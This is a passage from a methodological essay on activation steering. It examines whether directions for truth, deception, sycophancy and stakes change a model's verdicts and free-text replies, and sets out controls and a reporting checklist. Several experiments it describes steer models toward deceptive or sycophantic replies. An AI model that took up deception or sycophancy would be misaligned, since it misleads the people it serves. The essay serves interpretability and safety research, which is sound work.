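On Anthropic-HH, the dataset of real conversations, the NIE at a coefficient of 2 was 1.34, so the steered model leaned further toward YES on low-stakes conversations than it normally does on high-stakes ones. But its own replies became only slightly more urgent, and much less coherent.

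On texts similar to the training data, steering toward "high stakes" changed both the verdict and the writing, but even there they did not change at the same rate. As the steering coefficient increased from 0.5 to 2, the NIE levelled off, rising only from 1.32 to 1.57, while the score for judged behaviour rose from 5.33 to 7.54.

For sycophancy, a push with a coefficient of 1 made the model less likely to label candid replies as sycophantic, but its own replies scored an average of 9.71 out of 10 for sycophancy. With 24 replies, at least 17 must have got the maximum score. At coefficients of 0.5 and 2, the average was about 1. The replies at 2 also got the lowest possible coherence score, so the push had apparently made the text incoherent.

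The replies at a coefficient of 1 were already badly damaged, with a coherence of 2.88, and may mostly have repeated the user's false claim. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that fully adopts the user's incorrect belief scores 10, so a garbled repetition of the claim could also score 10.

The attention direction had the highest NIE for sycophancy, 0.81 at a coefficient of 2, but the replies scored only 1.17 for sycophancy. An experimenter who chose a direction by its NIE would therefore have picked one that hardly changed the model's behaviour.

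### Limits of the comparison

The NIE divides the effect of steering by the normal difference between two classes, but the judged scores have no such denominator. A comparable measure for behaviour would be

(J−* − J−) / (J+ − J−)

where J− and J+ are the average judged scores of unsteered replies to prompts from the two classes, and J−* is the average for steered replies to prompts from the class without the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio report J− and J−*, but not J+. On Anthropic-HH, the mean difference raised the judged score by 0.71. If unsteered replies to high-stakes conversations average 3, this is 53 per cent of the normal difference. If they average 8, it is 11 per cent.

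The measure doesn't work for every dataset. In Roleplaying, an honest and a deceptive example share the same scenario and question and differ only in the assistant's answer. Removing the answer leaves two identical prompts, so J+ equals J− and the denominator is zero. In the deception data similar to the training set, all the prompts were identical without the answers, so Bajwa and Poesio did not score any replies. There is therefore no behavioural result to compare with the NIE of 1.53 at a coefficient of 2 on that dataset.

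Each average covers 24 replies, so small changes could also be due to chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the steered and unsteered scores vary independently, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two averages is about 1.1 points. The change on Anthropic-HH is smaller than that.

Bajwa and Poesio didn't check the judge against human raters, and some of its scores look odd. Unsteered replies to the prompts similar to the high-stakes training data scored only 4.17 for coherence, and steering raised coherence on AI Liar from 5.08 to 8.71.

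Another problem is that Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers where the mean difference had the highest NIE. They point out that this favours the mean difference over the two trained directions. It also favours the verdict over the written replies, because other layers might have changed the writing more. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, found that in its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the layers with the most balanced effects on two-option questions transferred poorly to free text.

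For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio may also have left out the best direction. The best detector was the mean difference computed from the last token of each reply, but they steered only with directions that draw on all the tokens. The sycophantic and candid replies follow a template and usually differ only at the end, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the difference. The attention probe can learn to give the final words more weight, which may be why it had the highest NIE for sycophancy, while the mean difference had the highest for the other two behaviours. Bajwa and Poesio also didn't check whether the sycophancy probes respond to agreement in general, including agreement with users who are right.

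### Negative coefficients and suppression

A safety engineer would usually want to reduce deception or sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio's experiment can't show that a negative coefficient does this, even if a positive one increases the behaviour, because every transcript they steered for the NIE already lacked it. A negative coefficient would push the model to find less deception in a transcript that has none.

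The results at negative coefficients have no consistent pattern. The NIE was nearly flat on Anthropic-HH and clearly negative for sycophancy. On Roleplaying, a coefficient of −2 along the mean difference raised the NIE to 0.12, a shift toward "deceptive". The same coefficient along the logistic-regression direction raised it to 0.37 on deception texts similar to the training data.

To test whether subtracting θ suppresses the verdict, an experimenter would subtract it while the model reads transcripts that show the behaviour, then use the formula for steering from true to false. Testing whether subtraction suppresses the behaviour itself requires prompts that already elicit the behaviour from the unsteered model. The unsteered replies to the sycophancy prompts scored about 1, the bottom of the scale, so those prompts are unsuitable for this test.

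On two of the datasets, the score had room to fall. On Roleplaying, where the scenario gives the model a reason to lie, unsteered replies averaged 6.71 for deception. Steering along the mean difference with a coefficient of −2 raised this to 7.96 and cut coherence to 2.96. On the low-stakes prompts similar to the training data, the same coefficient lowered judged urgency from 4.08 to 2.46, and coherence rose. Subtracting the direction may therefore calm the tone of a reply without making a deceptive one more honest, although two sets of 24 replies are weak evidence.

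Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered free text in both directions. Raj added a mean-difference vector at a single layer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the layer by its effect on multiple-choice answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered.

| Behaviour | Pushed against it | Not steered | Pushed toward it |
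|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Pushing against refusal reduced it, but pushing toward it did not increase it, and pushing either way slightly increased hallucination. Raj also did not check the judge against people, but the contrast with Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy results suggests that results depend heavily on the model, layers and prompts.

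A fixed-choice score can fall while the behaviour becomes stronger. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, very strong steering toward sycophancy made a model answer "Agree" to almost everything. "Disagree" was the sycophantic answer to 100 of the 300 test questions, so steering lowered the score on those. In free text, the same steering still made the model strongly sycophantic.

### Readable directions that give little control

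Other experiments have found directions that separate two classes well but give almost no control over what the model does. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes this gap as documented across multiple domains.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realisation effect. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less once the loss is realised, or settled. They computed the mean difference in activations between "realised" and "paper" prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 pairs. In 91 per cent of validation pairs, the realised prompt lay further along this direction than the paper one.

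They then steered the model on 648 casino and investment prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both the wager and the risk level was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, whether they steered toward "realised" or toward "paper".

Walsh and Barkett argue that a weak push can't explain this, because opposite pushes should still have had opposite effects. Noise could hide that reversal if both effects were small enough, but the stronger pushes were probably not too weak. The pushes ranged from 50 to 150 units, and the two kinds of prompt lay 137 units apart on average, if Walsh and Barkett measured positions along the direction scaled to length 1, as they did for steering.

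Realisation status may not normally affect Gemma's wagers at all. In a separate test that pooled 25 models, wagers did not follow the human pattern, and larger realised losses led to larger wagers. If the two kinds of prompt normally produce about the same wager, there is no difference for any direction to reproduce. Walsh and Barkett also tested only one layer and steered only the last token.

Walsh and Barkett also asked the model for a verdict, with the labels REALIZED and PAPER. A push of 100 units raised the share of REALIZED answers from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and the opposite push lowered it to 12.0 per cent. Without steering, the model's accuracy was 52.0 per cent on equal numbers of each kind of prompt, so it answered REALIZED only 4 percentage points more often for realised prompts than for paper ones. Dividing the rise of 5.8 points by this gap gives 1.45, which would be high for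 an NIE, mostly because the model distinguished the two kinds of prompt so poorly. Walsh and Barkett treat this test only as a diagnostic, partly because some prompts contained the instructions twice.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether a model's reasoning is on the right track. They trained a small model (3 million parameters) on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a wrong move. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end of the reasoning they ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time.

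Steering along these directions did not make the model better at the puzzle. The model normally solves about 71 per cent of problems, so it would get roughly 74 of the 256 test problems wrong without steering. The best results for the mean difference were 5 corrected answers and 4 spoiled ones. Steering all 22 attention heads along the probe directions corrected 3 and spoiled 7. The researchers also trained vectors directly to make correct final answers more likely, and the best result was 5 corrected and 3 spoiled.

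The pushes did affect the model's reasoning, changing its length and how often the model backtracked. Steering before every calculation changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The researchers compared steering strengths on only 16 validation problems, so they may have missed better settings. That is a less likely explanation for the failure, though, because three kinds of direction failed in the same way.

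There is also reason to expect that changing a model's assessment of its work won't improve the work. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 4 and the target is 7. A model that multiplies 1 by 2 is left with 2 and 4, which can't make 7. An accurate signal that this is a dead end would help the model go back. Pushing the signal toward "on the right track" could hide the mistake, and wouldn't show the model which numbers to add.

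### What evidence each claim needs

A high NIE directly supports the claim that a direction affects the model's verdict, provided a separate check shows that steering changes the judgement and not just the preference for an answer word. It does not directly support the claims that the direction affects what the model writes or gives useful control over its behaviour.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this by keeping a direction fixed and reassigning the letters A, B and C to the answers "taboo", "normal" and "expected". In one arrangement, steering still favoured the letter that had originally stood for the intended answer, by 3.00 in log-likelihood, but lowered the intended answer's score by 0.33. The letter effect appeared mainly in later layers, and on another dataset the meaning mattered more than the letter. Experiments that steer in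 early or middle layers may therefore be less prone to this effect, but reassigning the answer words is an easy way to check for it.

To support a claim about what the model writes, the experimenter needs free text from the steered model. If the two classes have different prompts, the experimenter also needs unsteered replies to prompts from both. The scoring should separate the behaviour from coherence, and people should check a sample of the scores. Gao and colleagues, for example, took the median score of three judge models for each of 918 replies and had human annotators check 180 of them. They too found that multiple-choice answers and free text can lead to different conclusions. The size of the push also matters. *The Geometry of Metaphor* used a push of one mean difference for the labels, but the model's explanations of adjectives changed most reliably with a push five times as large.

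Control is useful only if its effect holds on new prompts, goes in the direction the user needs, and doesn't weaken other abilities too much. Raj chose each steering strength on one set of questions, allowing a loss of at most 3 percentage points on three general tests, and then tested it on new questions without further adjustment. Of 55 settings, 48 still had the intended effect on multiple-choice answers, 44 stayed within the limit, and 40 did both. An experimenter who checked only for the intended effect would have accepted eight settings that exceeded the limit.

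## Other explanations of a high score, and the controls that test them

A high NIE has several possible explanations. Researchers often take it as evidence that the model represents a concept along the direction and uses it to answer. The direction might instead represent something that accompanies the concept, as the direction found using probable text seems to do for truth. Pushing the activations along the direction might also favour one answer word, disturb the model so much that almost any push would work, or affect the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Experimenters can test for each of these, and most of the tests require only a few more runs of the model.

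### A preference for an answer word

A push that only makes the model more likely to output the word TRUE raises the NIE as much as one that makes it treat the statement as true. Reassigning the answer labels separates the two effects, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with a direction for correctness. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets and then judged whether their own answers were correct. The researchers computed the direction as the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers, using prompts that asked for Yes or No, and steered along it three-quarters of the way through the network. The table shows how much steering changed the logit of the response that means "correct" minus the logit of the one that means "incorrect".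 One unit of push is one standard deviation of the hidden states along the direction.

| Meaning of the answers | Change per unit of push |
|---|---|
| Yes = correct, No = incorrect | 2.39 |
| A = correct, B = incorrect | 1.30 |
| B = correct, A = incorrect | 0.46 |

All three effects are in the intended direction, so the push did more than favour one word. But their sizes differ by a factor of five. Suppose that the push raises the preference for "correct" by j, and the preference for the letter A over B by a. Then

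j + a = 1.30

j − a = 0.46

which gives j = 0.88 and a = 0.42. On this simple account, about a third of the effect in the second row comes from a preference for the letter A. An experimenter who had used only that arrangement would have overestimated the effect on the judgement by nearly half. The Yes/No effect may include a similar preference for the word "Yes", but Jang and colleagues don't report steering with the meanings of Yes and No reversed.

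The letter preference, a, depends on the layer. Halfway through the network, the two letter arrangements gave 0.61 and 0.49, so a was only 0.06. Nine-tenths of the way through, the effect with B = correct was −0.16, so the push made the model less likely to give the intended verdict.

Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a direction only to read the model's judgement. Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the final layer, the AUC was 0.815 when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, but 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions it fell to 0.174, so the incorrect answer scored higher in most pairs. Halfway through the network, the AUC was almost the same for both questions (0.786 and 0.783).

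They also found a way to remove the part of the direction that depends on the instruction. For each answer, they subtracted the hidden state under one instruction from the hidden state under another. The answer being judged is the same in both, so the difference reflects only the instruction. The main directions of these differences, typically eight, form the columns of a matrix E. The cleaned direction is

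w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where w is the original direction. The cleaned direction raised the AUC for the "incorrect" question from 0.650 to 0.802, although the researchers had not used that question to find E. On average, about half of the original direction's squared length lay in the part they removed. A natural next step would be to steer along the cleaned direction, but their results for it concern only reading.

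Marks and Tegmark steered at the end of the statement and mostly before the middle of the network, where a preference for an answer word should be weaker. But their two solved examples already contained both labels, so some risk remains. Running the experiment with the labels both ways round and reporting both scores would test for this preference. If the output gap is the same in both arrangements, averaging the two scores on the logit scale cancels a fixed preference for one word.

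### A push of the same size in another direction

An experimenter can steer along other directions to test whether the direction matters, and not just the size of the push. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a correctness direction from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, then had each of six models write answers to the other 617. They varied the push along this direction from −5 to +5 units, each 5 per cent of the average length of a hidden state. In Qwen2-7B, raising the push from the lowest to the highest value reduced the error rate from 61 to 52 per cent.

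The table gives the reduction in error rate, in percentage points, for the learned direction, a random direction, and a direction at right angles to the learned one. Negative numbers mean the error rate rose.

| Model | Learned | Random | Right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
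| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction did better than both controls in every model, but the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. With 617 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error for a difference between two error rates is about 5.5 points if the two sets of answers vary independently, and the effects in the last three rows are all smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, the control at right angles had a larger effect than the learned direction, but with the opposite sign. Cho and colleagues also scored answers by word overlap with reference answers, which is a crude measure of correctness.

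A random direction and a direction at right angles to the learned one are almost the same control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so a random direction is already nearly at right angles to the learned one. A random direction is also easy to beat, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and it mostly misses the ones that matter. A stricter control draws the random direction from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the hidden states, which favours directions along which they vary a lot.

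Another control uses shuffled labels. The experimenter assigns "true" and "false" to the training statements at random, then computes a direction and steers along it as before. The labels no longer contain information about the concept, so any effect must come from the procedure. When Jang and colleagues did this, the effects were at most 0.005 per unit, compared with 0.46 to 2.39 for the real direction.

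*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a case where a control with shuffled labels revealed a problem that a random-direction control had not. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 63.8 percentage points. The model then had to explain a fixed answer, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanation depended on a direction representing the option in the cue.

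Removing that direction from a hidden state changed the probabilities for the first word of the explanation by 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue did. This effect was reliably larger than that of a random direction with matched covariance. But directions fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it, so most of the effect was not specific to the option that the cue named.

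One possible reason scrambled labels had an effect here is that Eftekharizadeh fitted the directions to differences between prompts with different cues. Even with the wrong labels, a direction fitted this way may point along something that changes with the cue. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so the control was not perfectly matched.

For an NIE, the experimenter has to set the length of the control push separately, because Marks and Tegmark's calibration would make it far too short. Projecting the mean difference onto a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically leaves about 1/64 of the activation gap. With shuffled labels, the two class means nearly coincide. If statements typically lie a distance r from their average and each class has n statements, the distance between the shuffled means is about

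r √(2/n)

With r = 10 and n = 200, this is 1. If the real activation gap is 4, the calibrated control push would be a quarter as long as the real one, so a low score from it would prove little. The control pushes should have the same length as the real push, or the same side effect on unrelated text, as in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison.

The experimenter needs several control directions, because a single one could score low by luck. Suppose the real direction scores higher than all 19 shuffled-label directions. If it were no different from them, the chance of this would be 1 in 20.

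Adding vectors of equal length changes the hidden state by equal amounts. But when the experimenter removes or swaps the component along a direction, the size of the change depends on the hidden state. In Llama-3.2-1B, swapping the cue direction between prompts passed all the tests that Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance. However, the swap changed the hidden state roughly three times as much as the scrambled-label control and twelve times as much as the random control, which could explain its larger effect.

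### Effects on unrelated words

Steering could make many other words more probable along with the correct answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed their normalized interaction effect to rule this out. They cut a statement off before the word that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in", and steer the last token. They then measure how the log probability changes for the correct ending ("Latvia") and for a random ending with the same number of tokens.

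They do this with a positive and a negative push, which gives four changes: C+ and C− for the correct ending, and R+ and R− for the random one. The interaction is

β = (C+ − C−) − (R+ − R−)

Suppose the positive push raises the log probability of the correct ending by 0.5 and that of the random ending by 0.3, while the negative push lowers them by 0.4 and 0.2. The total effect is 0.9 on the correct ending and 0.5 on the random ending, so β = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. More than half of the effect on the correct ending is therefore a general effect that the random ending shares.

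The score, which is the size of β in standard deviations, was 0.155 for the mean-difference direction at the strongest push, the lowest of the four directions tested. The highest, 0.439, came from the paper's own method, sAwMIL. It trains on every token of a statement, learns which tokens are informative, and separates true statements from false ones and from statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". TTPD, a method by Bürger and colleagues that models truth separately from whether the sentence contains a negation, scored 0.411.

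The mean difference therefore had some effect specific to correct endings, but a smaller one than the other directions had. This may be partly because its direction came from the last token of complete statements, while the test steered the token before the ending. TTPD scored high but classified statements poorly on datasets it had not been trained on, so a direction can change the right words without reliably detecting truth in the hidden state.

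The readout for an NIE compares the logits of two words, so raising all logits equally would not change it. But steering could still favour affirmative answers in general. To test this, the experimenter can steer the same hidden states and ask an unrelated question, such as whether the statement about "fruta" mentions an animal. Steering that affects only judgements of truth should leave these answers unchanged. If they move toward YES as much as the original answers moved toward TRUE, the NIE is not evidence about truth.

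### A pathway the model does not normally use

One component of a direction can separate true from false statements while another changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen when researchers patch part of a hidden state. In Eftekharizadeh's summary, the patch changes the output through a dormant pathway, although it seems to work through the part that represents the concept.

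Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every ordinary statement, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. The model gets its answer from a signal s elsewhere in the network, which is also +1 or −1, so the logit difference between TRUE and FALSE is

d = 3s + 6h₂

where h₂ is the second number. Without steering, d is +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones.

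A probe along (1, 1) classifies every statement correctly, because the first number differs between the classes. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0). Marks and Tegmark's formula then gives a push of (1, 1). Adding this push to a false statement raises h₂ from 0 to 1 and d from −3 to +3. The NIE in logits is therefore 1, even though the model normally uses neither number to answer.

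The mean difference avoids the problem in this example. The two classes have the same average on the second number, so the mean difference has no component along it, and steering along the mean difference has no effect on the answer. Directions trained to change the model's output are most at risk, because training can find the dormant number. Logistic regression has a related problem, because steering along its direction can change a feature that doesn't differ between the classes, such as city size in the earlier example.

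The mean difference is still not completely safe. The direction may come from a dataset in which the second number does differ between the classes, and the accumulated changes from several layers might trigger a response that later layers never normally produce.

In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations researchers would consider intuitive and desirable. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

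An NIE can still be meaningful when later layers ignore part of the direction, provided that the part that changes the answer normally differs between the two classes. Suppose both numbers differed between true and false statements, but later layers used only the second. Steering along (1, 1) would change the first number unnecessarily, but the effect would still come from the second, which normally helps determine the answer.

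A practical test is to take a false statement and replace its whole hidden states at the steered positions with those from the true version. In the example with the dormant number, this patching changes the first number from −1 to +1 and leaves the second at 0, so the answer stays the same. If steering along one direction closes much more of the gap than patching does, the steering probably has an effect that ordinary statements don't.

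### Erasing the direction

Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to change the model's answer, but not that it is necessary. Amnesic probing tests necessity by removing the information the direction encodes and checking whether the model does worse at its task.

The simplest version moves every hidden state to the same position along the direction:

h → h − [θ̂ · (h − μ)] θ̂

Here θ̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and μ is the average hidden state over both classes. Some experiments instead set the component to zero. Zero can be far from the component's usual value, so this can cause a large change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

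The result can use the same denominator as the NIE. If PD+ᵉ and PD−ᵉ are the average answers after erasure, the share of the output gap that remains is

(PD+ᵉ − PD−ᵉ) / (PD+ − PD−)

Suppose erasing a direction reduces the output gap from 1.10 to 0.88, so 80 per cent remains. The model can then mostly do without that direction, even if the direction has an NIE of 0.79. If only 5 per cent remains, and erasing a random direction leaves the gap largely intact, the model probably depends on the direction. Eftekharizadeh notes that amnesic probing already includes a comparison with random directions and a test of whether restoring the property restores performance.

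It is difficult to remove only the target information. A common method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that INLP also makes random changes to the representations, so the model might do worse because it has lost other information. The paper found that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted.

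Mean projection is the formula above with the mean-difference direction. LEACE also makes the two class averages equal, but changes the hidden states as little as possible on average. For two classes, it can be written as

h → h − Δμ [v · (h − μ)] / (v · Δμ)

where v = Σ⁻¹Δμ, the direction that logistic regression finds in the ideal case. LEACE therefore moves hidden states along the mean difference, but uses the probe's direction to decide how far.

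In the earlier example, the variances are 1 and 9 and Δμ = (3, 3). If μ is (0, 0), the average true statement is at (1.5, 1.5). A true statement at (1.5, 4.5) has a second number one standard deviation above that average. Mean projection moves this statement to (−1.5, 1.5), a distance of 4.24, while LEACE moves it to (−0.3, 2.7), a distance of 2.55. LEACE moves it less because it gives less weight to the noisy second number, whose high value mean projection treats as strong evidence of truth.

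Whichever method experimenters use, they have to measure its effect on the model's own answers. Cho and colleagues used a method called RLACE to erase a correctness direction from the hidden states of five models. In Qwen2-7B, the AUC of a probe fell from 0.908 to 0.505, which is close to chance, and the other four models gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. But it was the probe that detected correctness, and they did not test whether the erasure changed the models' answers. In their distributed alignment search, they swapped parts of saved hidden states and again measured a classifier's predictions, so neither result shows that the model needs the direction.

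Erasing one direction can also leave part of the concept intact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found separate directions for "true" and "false" that were not exact opposites. A model that uses both may still recognise false statements after an experimenter erases the direction for true ones. A large remaining gap therefore shows that the model has other information to use, but not that the erased direction was irrelevant.

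### Items that move the wrong way

An average can be high even when many answers moved in the wrong direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this for Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they computed a mean-difference vector from 250 examples and added it at layer 13 while the model answered 500 other questions.

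On average, steering raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other one, but it lowered it for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the dataset. At 50 per cent, steering shifts the logits towards the intended answer no more often than chance.

The NIE uses only averages, so it doesn't show whether steering has a similar effect on every statement. If the output gap is 1, and steering raises PD by 0.9 for two-thirds of the false statements but lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the NIE is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if steering raised PD by 0.5 for every false statement. The second case is much better evidence that the model uses the direction consistently.

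Braun and colleagues found two measurements that help predict how reliable steering will be, both using only saved hidden states. The first is the cosine between the steering vector and the difference h+ − h− for each pair of examples. A high average means that the differences point in similar directions. The second is how far apart the two classes are along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Datasets that scored higher on these measures had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

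Braun (2025) concludes in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single fixed vector is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. This is plausible, but scattered differences could also mean that the questions in a dataset don't all test the same behaviour.

Braun and colleagues also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied the instructions, the solved examples and whether the prompt already contained the answer. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors had similar average effects. Because quite different directions can have similar effects on the answer, a high NIE for one of them does not show that it is *the* direction along which the model represents the concept.

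### Damage to the model

A push that damages the model can also have a substantial NIE, as the earlier example of random answers showed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measured the side effects of 23 methods of controlling a model, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two Gemma-2 models. The tests covered fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to harmful requests and other properties. No activation-steering method made the model express the intended concepts more strongly than prompting did without causing larger side effects.

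Side effects generally grew with steering strength. On prompts unlike the training prompts, steering often still had its intended effect, but the side effects tended to be worse, especially on fluency and following the instruction. An experimenter who tests only prompts like the training ones could therefore underestimate the damage.

The goal of these experiments was to control open-ended writing, so a push of one activation gap may not cause similar damage. Because it could, the experimenter should measure side effects at the same layers and strength as the NIE. If the model still correctly answers unrelated questions about the steered statements, damage is a less likely explanation for its changed verdicts.

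### What to report

A sound report of an NIE should include:

- the text used to find the direction, the steered layers and token positions, and the size of the push at each layer compared with the activation gap there
- the average answers with and without steering, for both steering directions, in probabilities and logits, with confidence intervals
- the scores with the answer labels swapped
- the scores of several random and shuffled-label directions with pushes of the same length
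- the effect of replacing the whole hidden states at the steered positions
- the share of the output gap that remains after erasing the direction, and after erasing a random one
- the flip rate and the share of items that moved the wrong way
- the total probability of the two answer words, and the effect of the same push on unrelated questions and text
- judged free text from the steered model, if the claim is about behaviour and not just verdicts
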